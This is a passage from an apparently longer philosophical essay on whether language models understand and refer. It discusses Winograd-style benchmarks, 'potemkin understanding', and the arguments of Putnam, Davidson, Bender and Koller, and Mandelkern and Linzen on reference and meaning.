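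The pairing rules out a range of shortcuts. A system that always chooses the first noun, or the more common noun, gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50% over the whole test, no better than guessing. Levesque and his colleagues also tried to exclude sentences with giveaways, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant," which a program can solve just by associating "pregnant" with women and not with pills. Writing good pairs took so much care that the best-known collection has fewer than 300 sentences.

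Researchers could give a language model the test by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and taking the version the model assigned the higher probability as its answer. Early models did only moderately better than chance. Training on similar problems raised accuracy much further. In 2019 researchers released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers, after using a program to filter out many with easy statistical clues. A model trained on WinoGrande got about 90% of the original Winograd sentences right, and larger models have since matched human accuracy on WinoGrande itself.

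That is a real achievement, but the pairing excludes only shortcuts that ignore the word that changes. A model with enough practice may learn that "too small" tends to go with whatever comes after "fit in". This works for trophies and suitcases, and for a great many other things, without any further knowledge of containers. (With enough associations of this sort, it becomes hard to say what knowledge of containers is still missing.)

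*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada's (2025) doctoral thesis at McGill University, examines these tests most thoroughly. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as "the trophy" and "it" do. Researchers had often assumed that a system that could handle the hard, specially written cases could also handle the ordinary ones. Porada tested this by comparing language models, including Llama 3.1, with programs built to find coreference, on both Winograd-type problems and pronouns in ordinary documents. "Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task", which he published with his supervisor, reports that models that did well on the Winograd-type problems did relatively poorly on some of the supposedly easier pronouns.

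Porada finds that tests in the wider coreference family define coreference in different ways, for example in how they treat expressions that refer to a kind of thing rather than to a particular one. The tests also rank the same models in different orders. If two tests of one ability rank models differently, at least one must also be measuring something else.

In another experiment, Porada tested how consistently models judge whether an event is plausible. Readers often need such judgements to work out what a pronoun refers to. A model that rates it plausible that a child likes marmalade should also rate it plausible that a child likes some food, but the models he tested were often inconsistent between specific and general descriptions. He concludes that language models have improved on earlier systems but often fail after slight changes that one would expect a person to handle.

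Some of the models in the thesis are several years old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. The conclusion about the tests is less dated. A high score on Winograd sentences is stronger evidence that a model can handle those sentences than that it can handle pronouns in general. Even a perfect test of coreference would not test reference, because a system can work out that "it" and "the trophy" stand for the same thing without being connected to any trophy.

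### Explaining a concept and using it

Teachers often take a student's good definition of a concept as a sign that the student understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference may fail for a language model. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then fails to produce a rhyme where the scheme needs one. When asked, it correctly says that the words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that hid the absence of real ones.

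Their argument begins with why exams work on people. Anyone's interpretation of a concept such as "haiku" can be written as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string that fits the concept and 0 to each that doesn't. One function, *f*\*, is correct. Of the countless possible ways to get a concept wrong, people make a fairly small number of structured mistakes. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a question about syllables will expose the mistake.

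A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that only someone with the correct interpretation could answer correctly, given the mistakes people actually make. In symbols, if any human interpretation *f* agrees with the correct interpretation *f*\* on the keystone, then *f* = *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation is wrong elsewhere.

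In likelihood-ratio notation, a keystone is a test for which P(E given not-U) is zero *among people*. We can extend this to models only if their possible mistakes also fall within the human range. Millière and Buckner likewise say that a test's validity depends on background assumptions about its subjects. For example, a bar exam can be a good test of lawyers but a bad test of language models, even if the questions haven't leaked.

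To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then tested whether it could identify examples that fitted the concept, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases.

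| Task | Wrong answers overall | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit an example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Their published "potemkin rate" for classification, 0.55, is twice the error rate. Guessing would be right half the time, so they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance. The table gives the undoubled figure.

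These are high error rates for models that had just given the right definition, but they don't show that the errors are unlike human ones. Showing that would require people who could define the concepts to attempt the same tasks, and the study had no such group. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with selected examples. Some of the tasks sound difficult for anyone. One was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student might understand Pareto optimality and still get this wrong, just as many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one.

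The researchers partly addressed the complaint that a definition is too easy a test. They simulated a stricter keystone, which credited a model with the concept only if it gave a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This makes a poor choice of keystone a less likely explanation for the results, but it doesn't replace the missing human comparison.

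In another experiment, which didn't depend on people, the researchers had each of nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then classify them in a separate query. GPT-4o's classifications didn't match its earlier output in about 32% of cases, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini. So even at the time, this kind of inconsistency was serious in some models and nearly absent in others.

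An automated version started from ordinary exam questions. A model that answered one correctly had to write related questions, answer them, produce slightly wrong versions of the answers, and grade the results. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on potemkins, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But a disagreement between a model's answer and its grade may come from a slip in grading. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. That failure could come from carelessness about family trees rather than a defective concept of a cousin.

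Millière and Buckner warn against drawing simple conclusions from a model's errors. Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the language. Sceptics use the distinction to argue that a model can perform well without being competent, but it also implies that a competent model can perform badly. Anyone who excuses an error should have independent evidence of its cause, since otherwise no failure could count against a model.

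The study tested only models from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages can't establish anything about 2026 models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those percentages. Anyone who cites a human exam as evidence that a model understands something still has to show that a model without understanding would probably have failed it.

### Whether behaviour can exclude a mechanism

Konigsberg argues that no test that records only outputs can reveal which mechanism produced them, however well it is designed, because many mechanisms can produce the same output. A correct answer to a sum might come from applying the rules of algebra, from a nearly identical problem in the training data, or from some process that nobody has described yet.

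This is plainly true of a single answer and nearly as true of a single test score. But his own best examples of evidence about hidden processes are behavioural. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two, and the children said "wugs". They couldn't have been repeating a word they had heard, because nobody had ever used it, so they must have been applying a rule. Berko had ruled out a specific mechanism, imitation of that word, using only the children's behaviour.

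In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. People took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of difference in angle, as if they were turning the object in their minds. Recording only whether their answers were right or wrong would not have shown this relationship.

Language models have had similar treatment. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence with a number in it to school maths problems, and the accuracy of some models dropped by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg says the researchers could learn this only by going beyond the behavioural framework. If "behavioural" means "consisting of a single score", they did. If behavioural evidence includes how outputs change with inputs, as it does here, they were simply collecting more of it. (He also says that a person who understands arithmetic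 wouldn't be confused by the extra sentence, which is optimistic about people.)

Konigsberg disagrees with defenders of behavioural testing less than he seems to. They can accept that many mechanisms fit any one result and reply that far fewer fit a well-chosen series of results. He himself recommends tests of this kind, on which reasoning and memorisation would fail in different cases.

The invented example from earlier shows what a second test can add. A pass on the rewritten sentences multiplied the odds of understanding by only 3.6, because a system that had memorised them would usually pass. Suppose the examiners now write fresh sentences that have never been online, and again arrange them so that the shortcut gives wrong answers. A system that understands passes 90% of the time, one that memorises 10%, and one with the shortcut 5%. If each system's results on the two tests are independent,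 passing both multiplies the odds by

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.10) ≈ 35.

Konigsberg is partly right, because the calculation includes only the rivals that somebody thought of. An unfamiliar mechanism that passes both tests would lower the figure. Different mechanisms may even behave identically on every test that anyone could run. Block's table is an extreme case, since no conversation within its time limit could expose it. The table can be ruled out because it would be too large to store, not because of the answers it gives.

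If examiners know that a model is far too small to store the answers, and it keeps answering new questions correctly after they have removed the known clues, they can conclude that it works out many of the answers by some more general method. Searle would still deny that such a method amounts to understanding.

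## Putnam's and Davidson's machine that can only converse

Suppose examiners have ruled out stored answers and every shortcut they can think of, and a machine still talks sensibly about apples. Searle would object to how it works inside, but the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson, as semantic externalists, were concerned with its connection to the world. They thought that a machine could process language just as well as a person and still not refer to apples, because nothing had ever connected its words with apples.

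### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument for externalism is a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear, tasteless liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", isn't H<sub>2</sub>O but a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth say the same sentences and have the same things going on in their heads. Putnam argues that the woman on Earth nevertheless refers to H<sub>2</sub>O when she says "water", and her double refers to XYZ. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two couldn't really be exact copies, but philosophers usually overlook this.)

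Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, used such examples against two assumptions in the traditional theory of meaning: that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. The doubles are in the same psychological state, but their words apply to different liquids, so no notion of meaning can satisfy both assumptions.

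So in the Twin Earth example, two transcripts could match letter for letter while their words referred to different things. But both women do refer to something, so Putnam needed another example to show that a conversation can leave open whether a speaker refers to anything at all.

### The Turing Test for Reference

Putnam gave that example in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't intend to draw him, so Putnam says it hasn't depicted him, despite the resemblance. Likewise, he thinks a string of words isn't about apples just because it looks like a sentence about apples.

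Putnam then adapts Turing's game into a "Turing Test for Reference". An interrogator converses with an unseen partner to find out whether the partner uses words to refer to things, as the interrogator does. Putnam imagines a machine that passes although it has no sensors and doesn't control a body. It can talk beautifully about the New England countryside, but it couldn't recognise an apple if someone put one in front of it.

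Two kinds of rules connect people's talk about apples to apples themselves. *Entry rules* lead from experience to words, as when someone sees an apple and says "There's an apple". *Exit rules* lead from words to action, as when someone says "I'm going to buy some apples" and goes to the shop. The machine has only rules that lead from words to other words. If someone connected two such machines and let them play the game with each other, they would go on "fooling" each other forever, even if the rest of the world vanished. Putnam concludes that the machine no more refers to apples than the ant's track refers to Churchill.

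The vanishing-world example doesn't establish Putnam's conclusion on its own. Two historians arguing about Napoleon in a windowless archive would also carry on for a while if the world outside vanished. They would still be talking about Napoleon, who died two centuries ago, because their use of his name traces back to him. Putnam's machine also has a link to apples through its builders, who had seen them. Putnam considers this link but dismisses it as too weak for reference, mainly because the machine would talk the same way whether or not apples continued to exist. He doesn't say how strong a link would have to be, and a language model's training text, written by millions of people who have seen apples, may provide a stronger one.

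The two kinds of rule also seem unequal in importance. Someone with total paralysis can't fetch an apple, but she can still think about the one she sees. Exit rules may therefore matter less for reference itself than for showing an observer what a speaker refers to. (Tools give a language-model agent something like both kinds of rule, at least for files and websites.)

Putnam calls his test excellent in practice, though not definitive. It is logically possible for something to pass and refer to nothing, but he considers this highly improbable. How improbable it is depends on what exists to take the test. In 1981 only people could have passed, but now some machines converse very well without any sensors. If their words don't refer, the test is no longer excellent, and running it again wouldn't reveal whether they refer.

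Putnam's verdict on the machine relies on a causal theory of reference, according to which a speaker can refer to things like apples only through the right sort of causal interaction with them. He used the same theory to argue that people can know they aren't brains in a vat, kept alive in a laboratory and fed illusions by a computer, since a brain that had always lived that way couldn't refer to vats. Ludwig rejects this argument because of Putnam's case for the causal theory itself, whereas most critics had faulted the step from the theory to the conclusion.

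### The permutation argument

*Reason, Truth and History* contains another argument about reference, the permutation argument, which seems to go further. According to this argument, even with a complete list of which sentences are true, nobody could work out what their words refer to.

A very small language is enough to show how this works. It has three names, for Paris, London and the Seine, and one predicate, "is a city".

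| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | London |
| "London" | London | the Seine |
| "The Seine" | the Seine | Paris |
| "is a city" | applies to Paris and London | applies to London and the Seine |

On the ordinary reading, "Paris is a city" and "London is a city" are true, and "The Seine is a city" is false. On the permuted reading, "Paris" names London, "London" names the Seine, and "The Seine" names Paris, while "is a city" applies to London and the Seine but not to Paris. The first two sentences are therefore still true and the third is still false, even though every name now refers to something different.

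The trick is to move the names and the predicate together. Write π for the rule that sends Paris to London, London to the Seine and the Seine to Paris. If a name originally refers to an object *r*, it now refers to π(*r*), and if a predicate originally applies to the objects in a set *F*, it now applies to those in π(*F*). Because π never sends two objects to the same place,

*r* is in *F* if and only if π(*r*) is in π(*F*).

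So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does any sentence built from them with "not", "and" or "or". "Something is a city" stays true and "Everything is a city" stays false, because the predicate still applies to two of the three objects.

Adding more words doesn't help. Suppose the language also has "flows through", which relates the Seine to Paris. The permuted version relates Paris to London, and since those are now the referents of "the Seine" and "Paris", the sentence "The Seine flows through Paris" is still true. There are six ways to arrange three objects, so five readings besides the ordinary one make the same sentences true, and two of these change the referent of every name. With *n* objects there are *n*! − 1 alternatives. (Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, gives a similar illustration with three words and five individuals.)

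The small example deals only with how things actually are. The theorem in the *Appendix* to *Reason, Truth and History* is meant to show that asking what would be true if things were different doesn't rule out the odd readings either. It states that if an interpretation settles what each predicate applies to in every possible world, and at least one predicate applies to some things but not others in at least one of those worlds, then a different interpretation makes the same sentences true in each possible world.

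Putnam illustrates this by reinterpreting the words in "A cat is on a mat". If a possible world contains both cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" applies to cherries there and "mat" to trees. If it has cats on mats but no cherries on trees, both words keep their usual application. In all other worlds, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The sentence is then true in exactly the worlds where a cat is on a mat, because no cherry is ever on a quark. The actual world has both cats on mats and cherries on trees, so "cat" applies to cherries in it.

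Anyone who uses this argument to show that language models refer to nothing must say the same about their own words, because it applies equally to people. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam thought the conclusion that reference is so indeterminate was absurd, and used it against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that truth is a match between words and a world independent of minds.

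The natural reply is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that a perverse interpreter can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. Realists responded that the causal relation itself fixes what "cat" refers to, however anyone interprets the word "cause". The realists seem to have the stronger argument, because a relation can hold between two things without anyone describing it.

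Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, discusses a different reply from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis held that some classes of things are natural and others arbitrary, and that words refer to natural classes where these fit. Cats form a fairly natural class, while things that are cats in some possible worlds and cherries in others don't.

If reference requires causal contact, Putnam's machine doesn't refer to cats, unless its builders' contact with them counts. If Lewis is right, the machine might refer to them, because the class of cats is natural whether or not the machine has ever encountered one.

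### Radical interpretation

Davidson approached meaning by asking how a listener could come to understand a stranger. In *radical interpretation*, the listener works out the speaker's meanings and beliefs from scratch, without a dictionary or a bilingual interpreter. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, stresses that Davidson wanted to explain what it is for words to have meaning, not just how people find out what words mean. He could hope to do both at once because he assumed that meaning is public, so that a well-equipped observer could learn everything there is to a speaker's meaning.

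The interpreter tries to build a theory that pairs each of the speaker's sentences with its meaning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, the theory does this by showing how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their parts. For example, it would tell the interpreter that "Es schneit", said by a German speaker, is true if and only if it is snowing near the speaker at the time.

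The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Davidson thought an interpreter could detect that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If a stranger says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word might mean "There's a rabbit", or it might mean "There's a fox" and the stranger has mistaken the rabbit for a fox. The interpreter can't work out either the meaning or the belief without already knowing the other.

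Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about what is in plain view. "Gavagai" then probably has something to do with the rabbit, though it might still mean that something furry, four-legged or cute is going by. The interpreter can wait for a cat and see whether the speaker says "Gavagai" again. As the theory grows, charity also requires the interpreter to treat the speaker's beliefs as largely consistent and their desires as reasonable. The aim is to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a mistake to them.

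An interrogator who can only type to a machine gets plenty of sentences that the machine seems to hold true, but can't see the circumstances in which it produces them. If the machine writes "It is snowing", the interrogator doesn't know whether snow, or anything else near the machine, helped cause the sentence. The principle of charity doesn't help, because the interrogator can't apply the assumption that a speaker is right about its surroundings without knowing what those surroundings are. In practice the interrogator reads the output as English and finds that it makes sense. That presupposes that the machine's words have their English meanings, which is part of what the interrogator was trying to find out.

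Seeing the circumstances wouldn't defeat the permutation argument. Putnam's reading of "A cat is on a mat" makes the sentence true in the same situations as the ordinary reading, so nobody could tell the two readings apart by observing cats and mats. Davidson accepted this and thought it harmless, comparing the choice between such readings to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. An observer who sees the circumstances can still link whole sentences to the situations in which they are true, which someone with only a transcript can't do.

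### Triangulation

To interpret "Gavagai", the interpreter looks for what caused the stranger to say it, but every utterance has many causes. Here the chain runs from the rabbit through the light it reflects to the stranger's eyes, nerves and mouth. It also runs back from the rabbit to its parents and eventually to the Big Bang. The interpreter must work out which link the utterance is about, which Verheggen calls the "distance problem". Even if the utterance is about the thing in the grass, it might concern the animal, its colour or its shape. Verheggen calls this the "aspect problem".

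Davidson's solution was triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and also to each other's responses. In his example, two lionesses hunt a gazelle, and each watches both the gazelle and the other lioness. If we draw a line from each lioness to what she is reacting to, the lines meet at the gazelle, not at the eyes of either lioness. That settles how far away the thing they are reacting to is, but Davidson thought the lionesses would need language to have the *concept* of a gazelle.

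Verheggen explains why in her reconstruction of the argument. To mean something by a word, a speaker must distinguish between cases that really are the same and cases that only seem the same. Someone who has never interacted with anybody has no way to check this, because whatever seems the same to them will count as the same. Two speakers can disagree about whether an animal is a rabbit or a hare, look again and settle the matter in a way that isn't simply up to one of them. To do this, they rely on the idea that a person can be wrong about how things are. The conclusion is that only someone who has triangulated in language with others can mean anything. They needn't have done so for every word, since people learn many words through other words.

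Unlike Davidson, Verheggen doesn't think the distance problem is a real problem, because a lone animal can react to things in its environment without a partner. Some critics she cites go further. They grant that people need conversation to acquire the concept of objectivity, but deny that people need this concept for their words to have meaning. This objection seems serious, because a toddler may use "dog" for dogs, and accept correction when she uses it for a cat, well before she has any general idea of objective truth. Verheggen answers that causes don't fix a word's meaning unless speakers themselves settle which causes count, and that speakers can't do this without some idea of getting it right.

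The argument also contains a circle, since speakers must already have a language to triangulate in the way that having a language requires. Verheggen accepts this but says the circle isn't vicious, because Davidson is giving necessary conditions for meaning, not explaining how language starts. If so, triangulation is of limited use as a test for machines, because it could rule out a machine that had never triangulated but couldn't establish that a machine meant anything by its words.

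Commentators also disagree about whether a speaker must actually have had an interpreter. Kathrin Glüer treats the radical interpreter as a "dramatic device", which would imply that a speaker only has to be *interpretable*. A robot that responded to rabbits in the right way might then qualify even if nobody had ever spoken to it. Verheggen thinks that Davidson always required real interaction, so the robot would also need a history of talking with people about things they could both perceive.

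A chatbot has had many exchanges with people, but usually about things it couldn't perceive, such as rabbits. The text of the conversation is an exception. If the interrogator asks how many words were in the last message, both can inspect that message, the machine can miscount, and the interrogator can correct it. So even in a typed conversation, the two have access to a very small part of the world in common. This is some reason to think that the machine refers to those words when it seems to talk about them, but it isn't a reason to think that the machine refers to rabbits.

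### Davidson on Turing's test

Davidson applied these ideas to Turing in his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). He agreed with Turing that what a thinker is made of shouldn't matter. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would still consider his friend a person and would change his mind about what a person might be made of. He also had no objection to judging minds by external evidence.

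Davidson first dropped the human competitor from Turing's test, because a machine might think even if anyone could distinguish it from a person, or might pass as a person by a trick. (Akoğlan's article *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (2024) describes PC Therapist, a program that convinced five of the ten judges at the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, largely because its whimsical manner hid its incoherence.) In Davidson's version, the interrogator talks to a single object and decides whether it thinks. Since the interrogator has only the object's words to go on, he can tell *that* it thinks only by working out *what* it thinks, and so what its words mean.

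Davidson says that if the object's answers are grammatical, relevant and well informed, this can't be an accident, and knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But the conversation can't rule out that the knowledge is someone else's. A programmer who understood English might have given the object only connections between words, arranged to produce sensible answers. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in the answers, but the programmer would have supplied it, and the object wouldn't mean anything by them.

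People ordinarily have two ways of learning what someone means. They can see that the speaker is human and infer that she learned her words as other people do, in the presence of the things the words stand for, or they can watch what she responds to. Turing's test prevents both. Davidson therefore complains that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas the usual objection to behavioural tests is that they don't look inside the machine.

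Davidson therefore proposes to bring the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch it respond to things they can both perceive. Its body now matters, because it must be able to respond to many of the same features of the world as the interrogator. He doesn't say how much like a person it would have to be. He suggests that thoughtfulness is a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child.

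Watching a computer may still not be enough to show that it means anything by its words. It might say "That's a dog" whenever there is a dog in front of it because someone gave it a sensor and a program that produced those words. Davidson borrows an argument from Putnam about a man who has never met a dog and learned the word "dog" from "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. When he first sees a dog he calls it a "dog", as anyone else would, but he is mistaken because his word applies to cogs. His present dispositions match those of an ordinary speaker, and only his past is different. The computer has had no experience of dogs or cogs, so Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything.

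Davidson concludes that thought and meaning need a particular sort of history. Marcia Cavell, who introduces the collection, describes it as a history of engagement with others and with objects in the world. Computers can in principle have such a history. People routinely infer one another's pasts. If an interrogator can't do this with a machine, Davidson suggests watching it long enough to observe some of its history.

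### What an observer must see and what a speaker must have

Davidson's essay makes two claims, and each could be true without the other. The first, about evidence, is that an interpreter can't tell what a speaker means without learning how the speaker's words depend on the world. The second, about history, is that the words have no meaning unless the speaker has had the right dealings with people and things.

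A woman typing in another room has the history, but an interrogator who doesn't know that she is human can't see it. In "Representation and Interpretation", another essay in the same collection, Davidson imagines the opposite case. Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. An interpreter who watched it respond to dogs and chairs would find nothing wrong. Davidson says it has no thoughts, because it has never had any dealings with the things it appears to talk about.

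The claim about evidence is easier to defend. If a programmer could make a machine without semantics give the same typed answers as one with it, those answers would do little to distinguish the two. But the interpreter needn't watch firsthand what causes the machine's words. Davidson allows that someone could tell the interpreter about the machine's past, and a reliable record of what the machine responded to should also be enough.

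The claim about history is harder to accept. Within a few hours the swamp copy will have begun to acquire a history by eating breakfast and talking to the neighbours. At some point, presumably, its words start to mean something, though its behaviour need not change when they do. Davidson admits that it isn't clear exactly what history various kinds of thinking require. His view also fits awkwardly with his assumption that meaning is public, because the copy and the original would behave identically although only the original would mean anything. He could reply that the past is public too, since somebody could have seen the lightning strike, but no test of how the copy behaves now would reveal the difference.

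Like Searle, Davidson holds that a purely formal description of a program doesn't include what its symbols mean. In his view, this shows only that someone could know the program without knowing what a device running it thinks, or whether it thinks. He says explicitly that it doesn't prove the device has no semantics.

### Could a machine think without these connections?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that some concepts require causal links, but holds that a machine without such links could still think. He imagines Robo-John, a being that behaves just like an ordinary man called John but formed by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he isn't referring to Plato, because nothing connects him to Plato. Kuczynski accepts this, but sees no reason to conclude that Robo-John has no thoughts at all.

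Kuczynski compares Robo-John to a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as a normal brain, but from different sources. It couldn't think about Socrates or water. In his view it could still dream, do mathematics and understand what a leg is, since that means knowing what legs do. If it were a duplicate of Einstein's brain, it wouldn't be stupid. He argues that missing links to the world therefore take away only particular concepts, so if Turing's machine can't think, there must be another reason.

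This exposes a gap in Davidson's essay. From the premise that the computer can't mean *dog* by "dog", he quickly concludes that there is no reason to think it means anything. But an argument in his "Representation and Interpretation" might close the gap. He says there that a computer that tells a traveller when Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin doesn't itself know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or where Turin is. To have one belief, a thinker needs a great many others. If most of those beliefs require causal links, a thinker that lost its link to Plato would lose only some thoughts about Plato, but one with no causal links at all might have no thoughts.

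Kuczynski anticipates a reply along these lines and says that if it is right, people should stop defining intelligence as skill in handling propositions, since Einstein's duplicate would obviously still be intelligent. He concedes in a note that Davidson may never have explicitly said that concepts consist in causal connections, the view Kuczynski attributes to him.

It would be less obvious that the duplicate is intelligent if it weren't a human brain. Readers know what it is like to dream, and they imagine the brain having similar experiences. They can't assume that a machine has such experiences, because whether it does is part of the question. Kuczynski himself leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

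The example of the leg is more useful for the question about language. Much of what a person knows about legs consists of inferences, for instance that an animal with a broken leg will have trouble walking. A machine might grasp many such inferences even if its names for particular people and places referred to nothing. Conversation could then be good evidence of inferential semantics but poor evidence of referential semantics. Davidson would resist dividing meaning this way, because he thought a network of beliefs gets its content partly from what causes some of those beliefs.

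Akoğlan concludes in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* that sophisticated language models still don't overcome Davidson's objection. The objection about evidence seems right for a model that only converses, since its users can't see what its words respond to. It is less clear whether such a model also lacks the history it would need to mean something by its words. Davidson accepted that a knowledge of dogs would have played some role in the computer's past, but doubted that this was enough for the computer to mean anything by "dog". However, he was thinking of a programmer's knowledge, whereas a language model is shaped by what millions of people have written, some of them about dogs that were in front of them.

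## A model trained only on text and whether its history gives its words reference

A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with dogs, though many of the people who wrote the text had. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that such a model can't learn what words mean, and they illustrated the argument with a thought experiment about an octopus.

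Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at spotting patterns, and he eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then he cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

The octopus, replying as B, manages small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, he can reply with a vague compliment, since A will interpret it as a sensible answer. But when a bear comes after A, who picks up some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them, the octopus can't work out what would help because he doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

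Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus in their thought experiment observes plenty of forms but never what those forms relate to. They argue that nobody can learn a relation by studying only one side of it, and that a language model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.

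The bear is the weaker part of the story, because whether the octopus fails depends on what the islanders have discussed. If they had exchanged thousands of messages about animals and spears, he could probably have passed on good advice. Present-day chatbots have learned from far more text than that, and they readily suggest ways to hold off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still comes from other people's experience, and that the octopus would understand it no better than before. But then his failure isn't evidence for their view, since they would hold it even if he had succeeded.

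### Referring to someone after reading one sentence

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether a model really receives only form. In their example, a student called Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a single sentence claiming that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about either man, just as Putnam's ant did not draw Churchill.

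Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with the American philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone first gives a thing its name, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the end of a long chain of this kind refers to whoever is at the beginning, however little the speaker knows about that person. (Real names often have messier origins, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge.)

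Luke can't even infer that people in Peano's day called Peano by that name. Suppose Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries knew both men as "Georg Kreisel", and people only later gave them the names we use. Luke would still refer to Peano.

Words for kinds of thing can work in a similar way, with help from experts. Putnam gives the example of a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she still says something false, because she uses "beech" for whatever the experts call beeches. Philosophers call this *deference*.

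A model's training text comes from people whose words are already linked to their referents by such chains. Mandelkern and Linzen think that if a model learned the name "Peano" from the same sentence Luke did, the name may refer to Peano when the model uses it, for the same reason it does when Luke uses it, although nothing in the string of letters identifies him. They think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave this open, but think that the model's fluent conversation makes it look more like Luke than like the ants. They argue only about whether a model's words refer, not about whether the model itself refers to anything.

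Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, through which he gradually learns to exchange messages with people outside. When he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would say he refers to Peano. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference needs direct contact with the world. It is less useful for deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because Izzy is human, and readers will naturally assume he has human thoughts and wants to be let out.

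On this account, the octopus's word "coconut" may refer to coconuts because he took it from A and B, whose use of it goes back to coconuts. Bender and Koller could accept that, since they asked whether the octopus could *learn* what the word means, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether it *has* a referent. Someone who has overheard "boson" can refer to bosons without understanding the word, and the octopus may be in that position with nearly every word he uses. If the externalist reply is right, reference requires so little that a model's words could refer without the model understanding any of them.

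### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke held that a hearer who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't meet it either, and that this is one reason their output has no meaning.

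Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate the difficulty and reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since children use names successfully without a clear idea of a speech community. The intention would have to be implicit, and they don't claim to know whether a model could have it.

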